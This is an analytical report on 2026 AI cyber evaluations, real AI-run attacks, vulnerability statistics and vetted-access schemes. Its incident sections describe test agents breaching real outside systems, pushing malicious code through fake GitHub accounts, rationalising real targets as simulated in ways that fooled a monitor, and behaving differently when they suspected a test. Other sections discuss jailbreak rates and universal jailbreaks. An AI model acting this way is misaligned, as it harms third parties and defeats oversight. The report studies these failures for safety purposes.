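If a model succeeds half of the time, the margin of error on its measured success rate is about 31 percentage points with 10 attempts and 10 points with 100. Ten times as many attempts therefore make the estimate only about three times as precise, and a single attempt can take days. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running the tests whose results are still uncertain and stops the rest.

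Rules meant to exclude lucky successes can make a model look less capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass this test only about 8% of the time, so the rule screens out most flukes. But a model with a 30% chance would still fail more than half of the time, even though that success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

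AISI bases time horizons partly on experts' guesses about how long tasks take, so errors in those guesses affect the horizons. If every guess were twice the true time, every model's horizon would also double, but the doubling time would not change. The trend will be wrong if the guesses become less accurate as tasks get longer. For instance, if experts overestimate mainly the longest tasks, the newest models will look better than they are, and progress will look too fast. Recalculating the result on random samples of the same tasks can't reveal this error, because the samples contain the same guesses. The only real remedy is to pay more experts to do long tasks, but few people are both qualified and free for several days.

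A test becomes saturated when models solve nearly all of it, as happened with AISI's longest narrow tasks. The score then shows that a model is good enough to pass, but not how far its ability exceeds what the test requires. Cost and speed can still separate the models for a while, as they did with the two Astra models on Zero Energy. Eventually evaluators need harder tasks, which take a long time to make.

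Governments have begun to agree on common methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first shared guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

### Tests that reached real systems

To find out what a skilled attacker could achieve, evaluators give a model a difficult goal, plenty of time and few restrictions. In 2026, several agents under these conditions attacked systems unrelated to the test.

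In July, agents running ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of exploit development, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agent behind the breach also accessed four other public services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it isolated its systems better, tightened network controls and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

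OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary customers, but less relevant to capability tests, since evaluators often switch those safeguards off.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. It had missed the fourth, from January, and found it in August while gathering records for METR.

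Anthropic notified the organisations affected and then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Even so, the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a laboratory that has reported no incidents may have had some without noticing.

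AISI's own incident, in which an agent used false identities to promote malicious code, also took place in July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. Besides the volunteer who refused the code, they had approached other users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. One member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it only in an isolated environment. An agent also left messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used.

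Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic are affected too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

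### Did the model know that its targets were real?

In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the main fault lay with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues examined for AISI whether it did.

The researchers took the record of the original run, up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had it condensed into the kind of summary agents use to keep track of long tasks. They then added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from there in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers also asked it directly about the attack.

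A questionnaire is a poor test of whether a model will stay within its authorised task. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it carried on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do real harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the volunteer was real, only three Anthropic models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

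The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its goal of finishing the task influenced its conclusions about what was safe. For example, it inferred that the volunteer was an AI because the volunteer's project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid arguments they identified all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. However, the researchers had no access to the details of the model's training, so they can't say with confidence what caused the bias.

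This kind of reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads it may accept a false explanation of why an attack is harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident.

The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each scenario gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a clearly defined target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

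| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
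| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly described such an attack as harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring if those were its real reasons.

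### What a zero in a simulation shows

Another zero came from OpenAI's test with tempting targets, which GPT-5.6 Sol pursued 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never pursued. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face breach, using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placing these decoys in the surrounding security systems. The safeguards on OpenAI's public products were not blocking either model.

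This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that situation. Sol's attempts show that the decoys were tempting and within reach, so a lack of opportunity alone does not explain why Astra made none. Astra also solved some tasks honestly, so it had not just given up.

A test that finds no bad behaviour can still miss rare failures. If a model behaves badly with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 20 clean runs, *q* could be as high as about 14% before the chance of a clean record fell below 5%. With 100 clean runs, that limit is about 3%. A company that runs an agent a million times a month would want a much lower limit than any practical number of simulations can provide.

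The larger problem is that the next situation may be different. OpenAI's decoys were part of the test's surroundings, while AISI's scenarios involved outside organisations and software projects. In AISI's scenarios, the same model tried to attack outsiders in about a third of runs. A model might learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule. Developers also train models partly in response to past incidents, so a new model may be best prepared for a test based on the last incident.

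Models may also behave differently if they detect the simulation. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the other models. If Astra attacked because its reasoning treated the attack as harmless, the 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people. But Mythos 5 also described real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its situation as simulated.

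A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, which would make the measured rate of misconduct too low. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often and considered this far more often. AISI can't tell whether they have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how to explain the improvement.

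More realistic simulations would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

### Making tests safer without making them useless

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments before resuming most of its tests around 1 October. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

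Some of these precautions can make the results less accurate. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so an agent without internet access may seem weaker than it would be if a criminal used it. AISI's Zero Energy results have this limitation. Evaluators can put copies of useful tools and websites inside the test network, but the agent may notice poor copies and change its behaviour. Live monitoring avoids this trade-off if the agent can't detect it, but it must be fast enough to stop an action before it reaches anyone.

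Other precautions reduce a test's accuracy little, if at all. After faulty task descriptions contributed to its July incident, AISI began checking more carefully that its tasks are correctly described and that a model can solve them in the intended way. Excluding impossible tasks loses no useful measure of capability. In an earlier test that a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

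Evaluators can also state the limits of a task more clearly. AISI had not told the agents in its July tests to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Mythos 5's response to the explicit ban suggests that such an instruction would prevent many attacks but not all.

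## Do the test results match what attackers do?

In real attacks, AI agents have carried out many of the steps that tests suggested they could, mostly using standard tools against known weaknesses. The evidence for this is patchier and harder to compare than test results, because it comes from whatever investigators catch, while evaluators choose the conditions of a test.

### What developers can see

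A developer can examine activity on its own service, so it often sees what attackers do there, including failed attempts that no victim would notice. It can't see what people do with other companies' models, or with open-weight models on their own computers. Even the 12,000 attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues drew on include only those that somebody noticed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. In another, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In most of the cyber cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed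 the stolen data.

Anthropic warns that these are its most notable cases and not typical misuse, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are. Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 banned accounts. Most of the account owners wanted help with preparation, and 69% used the model to develop malware or other tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, an ability that tests such as MHBench and The Last Ones measure.

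That may be changing. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, which ended in March 2026. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, which may have left out people who asked for little.

Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used models to work faster and rarely to carry out new kinds of attack.

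Stolen API keys make misuse harder to trace because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One political activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

Outside investigators see some of what developers miss. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a campaign that ran mainly on the open-source agent Hermes and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the public. Such discoveries are valuable, but they over-represent careless attackers.

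### Three recorded attacks

The best-documented cases differ in how much the AI did and in how well anyone can check.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | An estimated 80–90% of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved the main steps | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| JadePuffer ransomware, disclosed July 2026 | Apparently almost every step of the attack; no measured share | Set up and directed the agent; further role unknown | Data encrypted and databases deleted; no proof of theft |
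| Thai finance ministry, disclosed July 2026 | Explored machines and files without asking for approval; no measured share | Ran the operation and instructed the agent | Several systems compromised; no evidence of theft |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the report, the attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks for several agents. People approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, the use of stolen logins, and the final choice of data to take.

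The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Its meaning depends on what one counts. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator contributed at most about 14% of the working time (10 of 70 minutes). But it was the operator who decided to attack. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance reporting logins that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic names no victims and published no technical traces of this attack in its report, so outsiders can verify little.

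*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. The agent entered through a known flaw in one server, then attacked a separate database server using other old weaknesses. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records.

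The evidence that an AI ran the attack is fairly strong. The agent's code contained explanations of its reasoning, and it diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. It also acted on text that someone had planted for an intruder to find. The planted text and Clark's mention of a "jail" that captured files suggest that the first server was a honeypot.

Other details of the attack are less certain. The agent's code referred to a backup of stolen data, but Sysdig found no proof that any data had left the victim's systems. Sysdig also doesn't know where the agent got the database password, which a person could have supplied. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. However, the address works and has received money, and Sysdig could not tell whether the attacker controlled it.

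*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who objects that many reports leave out the person behind the agent. Walton thinks that person was an amateur, because a competent criminal would have kept the key. His objection is compatible with Sysdig's technical findings, since an agent may carry out every step after a person decides to attack, and Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions.

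The operator soon improved its methods. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) reports that the same contact address appeared in a second attack in July, this time with purpose-built ransomware that preserved a way to decrypt the files. The second attack hit the same entry server as the first, so it is not evidence that another victim was harmed. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, had seen no ready-made kits for such attacks on sale and considered the agents' output unreliable.

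*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) examines 585 files that the attacker left on an open server. It concludes that Hermes largely drove the operation, but the five agent logs it describes support a narrower claim. The logs show the agent looking for ways to gain more control of machines and searching a directory that included personnel records. They do not show how the attacker first got in, or that the agent wrote the many other attack tools on the server.

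The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry had not acknowledged the incident and did not respond to a request for comment. Hunt.io saw signs that the operators spoke Chinese but did not link them to a known group.

In at least one other case, the victim's government has confirmed the attack. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry did so in August 2026, after agents had reportedly reached the country's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Dream Security, a security company, claims that the agents showed unprecedented autonomy. The Hugging Face breach in July does not belong with these cases, because no attacker had told OpenAI's agent to carry it out.

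This evidence fits AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but it is much less informative about the newest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so its cases involved less capable models than the ones that produced the most striking test results.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe.

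In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examines the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale, and most of them test whether a model can exploit flaws. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models nearly completed.

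The size of the lead is uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, but there is good evidence of a real advance in exploiting flaws.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline, but it does not show that the new model was 3.6 times as good, because

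flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar.

If these organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching, older models could have produced the same increase without any gain in efficiency. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so higher spending could explain much of the rise.

Experience with Mythos Preview was mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the latest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Curl's developers had already used several of those tools, so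 there may have been little left to find.

The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This only partly supports the sceptics, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. An executive at the network company Cisco described a similar benefit in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Fewer false alarms save experts' time, which is often scarce. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that such models still needed people to direct them and check their results.

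The sceptics were therefore partly right about finding flaws, but the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence about capability.

### A constant share of a doubled total

Security organisations give each publicly recorded software flaw a number in a catalogue called CVE. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 according to another tracker, CVE.ICU. CVE.ICU's 2026 count was 97,664. VulnCheck says the share of flaws exploited has stayed near 1.4%.

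A constant share can sound reassuring, but if the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too:

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670

0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400.

The actual increase was probably smaller, because the share of flaws exploited was higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones that year, equal to about 1.8% of the flaws recorded. If the 1.4% figure holds for 2026, the number of exploited flaws has risen by nearly 60%, from 884 to about 1,400, with several weeks of the year left.

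Most of that rise would have come after June. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 12% more than the average half-year in 2025. If those were 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period, about 35,000 were recorded, which leaves about 65,000 for the next four and a half months. If attackers exploited the same share of those, the number of newly exploited flaws rose from about 80 a month to about 200. This estimate uses rounded figures, and evidence of exploitation often arrives months after a flaw becomes public.

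VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% share by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number newly recorded. The share is therefore not the percentage of this year's flaws that attackers used. In 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's flaws by December, which means many of the 884 flaws were older.

Google's narrower count also shows an increase. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the company's research, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had a fix, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

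How much of this is due to AI is uncertain. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers believes that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the new entries, but this is an expert's estimate. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute the discovery of only 1,061 flaws to AI in the first half of the year, about 3% of the total implied above. These statements may both be true, because finders don't always say what tools they used. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), summarising a forecast by the security association FIRST, says that changes in reporting also raised the numbers.

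Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery was attributed to AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This gives no sign that flaws found with AI are unusually attractive to attackers. The figure doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to exploit flaws that somebody else found.

These counts don't measure damage, because criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Many attacks don't need a software flaw. Most of the data thefts that Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters began with stolen logins or access tokens, so they wouldn't appear in these counts.

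### Why capability and harm can diverge

Harm can lag behind capability because the strongest models are hard to obtain. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations, and later models have safeguards. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, and it can't count misuse it didn't detect.

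Attackers also tend to stick with familiar methods, because they already have tools, partners and ways of making money, and learning to run agents takes time. The most common techniques among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied hardly changed over a year, although the models improved a great deal. However, some attackers began using AI for live work inside networks, so these habits may not last.

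Older methods can also be enough. A criminal who can enter with a stolen password doesn't need an expensive zero-day. JadePuffer's agent relied on a default security key that had been public since 2020, and the attacker who targeted the Thai ministry had collected code to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2021. In cases like these, AI makes a familiar attack faster or cheaper, and the victim may see nothing unusual.

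Defenders use the same models. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, but by mid-2026 only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. The number of findings overstates the benefit where repairs lag behind. Publishing a repair can also help attackers for a while, because they can study it to learn how to attack systems that haven't installed it.

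Finally, some harm may already have happened without anyone noticing. Spies try to stay hidden, and a victim who discovers a break-in may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. The Thai operation had run for about two to four weeks before investigators found the server, and they might never have found it if the attacker had closed the directory.

These explanations lead to different predictions.

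| Main reason that harm lags behind capability | What investigators should then observe |
|---|---|
| Limited access | Attacks increase soon after open-weight models reach the same level |
| Attackers' habits | Attacks increase slowly after access widens, led by groups that already use agents |
| Older methods still work | Groups with strong models keep using stolen logins and old flaws until defenders close those routes |
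| Defenders use the same models | Organisations that use them suffer fewer break-ins than similar organisations that don't |
| Delayed detection | Later investigations trace many AI-run break-ins back to 2026 |

The NCSC expects stronger open-weight models during 2027, and their arrival will help to separate the first two explanations. A sharp rise in attacks within weeks would suggest that access had been the main limit, especially if investigators found those models on the attackers' servers. A slow rise would be harder to interpret, because the new attacks might also go undetected. Investigators could check for this by recording both when each break-in began and when the victim discovered it.

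Comparing organisations that use AI for defence with those that don't is also difficult, because companies that adopt the best models early probably also install updates faster and employ more security staff. A fairer comparison would follow similar organisations before and after some of them gained access to these models, and count successful break-ins instead of flaws found.

Several of these causes probably contribute. Google's finding that attackers increasingly exploit flaws that already have fixes suggests that older weaknesses still give them plenty of opportunities. The failed attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model show that access also matters to at least some attackers. To estimate how much each cause contributes, investigators would need to record the model, the scaffold and how the attacker got in for a representative sample of break-ins, including those where they found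 no sign of AI.

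## Who should be able to use these capabilities?

A developer that wants to keep attackers away from a capable model must decide who may use its cyber abilities and enforce that decision. The large American developers now put strong safeguards on the public version of a model and offer a less restricted version to people they have vetted.

### Layers of protection

Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also add automatic filters, which examine requests and answers and can block them even when the model would have complied. Some of the filters that OpenAI added for GPT-5.6 examine the model's internal activity as well as its text.

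A single request often looks innocent, so developers also examine what an account does over many conversations and may close the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Vetted access, by contrast, reduces restrictions for people who prove who they are and what they are authorised to do.

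Each layer is meant to stop harmful requests that the others miss. Suppose a model lets through 8.5% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of harmful requests overall. Less than 1% would get past both if the filter worked as well on the requests the model missed as on any others. It may do worse, because a request disguised well enough to get past one may also get past the other.

### Why an average refusal rate is weak evidence

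Developers test these protections by attacking them. OpenAI keeps past attempts to get around its rules and reruns them on each new model. It also uses automated attackers and outside testers to look for new weaknesses, and a team is on call day and night to investigate what they find. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker needs only one success. If a model refuses a share *r* of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

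1 − *r*ⁿ.

With ten attempts, this is about 59% for Astra and more than 99% for Sol. With 26 attempts, it reaches 90% even for Astra.

Real attempts are not independent, and an average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The 8.5% might be scattered at random or come from a few methods that nearly always work. In the second case, an attacker who knows one of those methods can succeed at once and share it with others. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates them even against the best-defended systems. It would be more useful than the average to know how long skilled testers needed to find such a method, and how much harmful work it made possible before another safeguard stopped them.

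Account checks limit the number of attempts an attacker can make. If OpenAI closed an account after three tries, the chance of success per account would fall to about 23% on the same simple assumptions. The attacker would then need new accounts, which are harder to get when the developer checks identities.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of vetted access in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models without the automatic cyber filters, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives them models with extra cybersecurity training, for work such as building exploits and simulating attacks.

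OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself still refused them. OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to comply with them. Red customers mainly gained this compliance, as the extra training did less for the model's skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some tests of building exploits, but Sol with Blue access did better on the standard version of ExploitBench and at finding flaws and reporting them clearly.

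Sol completed 1.5% of these requests under ordinary conditions, but it refused only 59% of requests in tests designed to get past its rules. The two sets of requests differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a low completion rate for straightforward requests is weak evidence of how Sol would respond to a determined attacker.

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires them to attest that their work is lawful, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. Since 1 September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account much harder to steal. When deciding on a request, OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* counts dual-use work as abuse if the person doing it has no authorisation or exceeds it, and forbids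 customers to pass their access on to outsiders.

An organisation without its own specialists can still benefit indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved security companies use the restricted models on their clients' behalf.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws, which OpenAI also classes as Critical. At first only selected Red customers could use it, and the rest were to get access over several weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that requests through OpenAI's API must by default come from networks the company has approved. A stolen password alone would therefore not be enough to use the model through the API.

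OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra at most cyber tasks. Irregular, the outside tester, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. If Irregular is right, the restrictions again limit access to the model's greater compliance at least as much as to its greater skill.

A model can still attack the wrong target on its own even when the customer has been vetted, as happened to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets. It checked this with the same kind of test it had used on Astra, in which easy targets surround a difficult task. Any attack on those targets counted as leaving the authorised scope.

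| Model | Runs in which it left its scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, no safety instructions | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, no safety instructions | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, with safety instructions | None observed |

The rate fell from about one run in 18 to one in 1,400. Measuring a rate as low as 0.07% takes more than 1,300 runs, so this is much better evidence than a few dozen runs without an incident. But Astra also did well in OpenAI's test and then badly in AISI's simulations. GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra, so it would be worth testing it in AISI's scenarios before relying on the lower rate.

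### How Anthropic separates Mythos from Fable

Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its November 2026 announcement, describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its public models, including the earlier Fable 5.1, block most cyber work. In October the company merged Project Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals. The combined programme has three levels. All three include Mythos, but organisations at higher levels are permitted to do more with it.

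*앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes who qualifies. The table compares the levels with OpenAI's.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Astra with full safeguards | Fable and other public models, which block most cyber work |
| Defence | Daybreak Blue, for approved individuals and organisations | Defence access, for public bodies, companies and universities |
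| Simulated attacks | Daybreak Red | Red-team access, which excludes work that could cause mass damage |
| Critical infrastructure | A separate group within Daybreak Red | Special access, for testing the protections of power grids, air traffic, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks |

Glasswing's existing members received special access automatically, while Anthropic vets new applicants together with the US government. An electricity company in another country may therefore need permission from American officials to test its defences with the best tools.

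Google has a similar scheme called the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended. They could interrupt legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

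Even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Developers can make the filter more lenient to block fewer legitimate requests, but it will then miss more attacks. Vetting users can avoid this trade-off, because the filter no longer has to infer the purpose of a request from an approved user.

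Access can make a big difference. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it probably describes one of the better results. Still, an organisation that is waiting for approval or doesn't qualify misses at least some of that benefit while attackers continue to work.

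Approved users also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters. This may be a serious objection for a company that handles secret flaws in its clients' systems.

### The case for narrow access and the case for wide access

The main argument for narrow access is that it gives defenders time. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that if access to a model that can build working exploits were unrestricted, people would misuse it faster than software maintainers could review their code. If large software makers get the model first, they can repair the systems that everyone else depends on.

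Narrow access also makes misuse easier to trace. With a few hundred known customers, a developer can monitor each one closely and ask what a suspicious project is for. But each account becomes more valuable to a thief, and the criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports have already used stolen keys and tokens. Hardware security keys and approved networks reduce this risk but offer little protection against a dishonest employee of an approved company.

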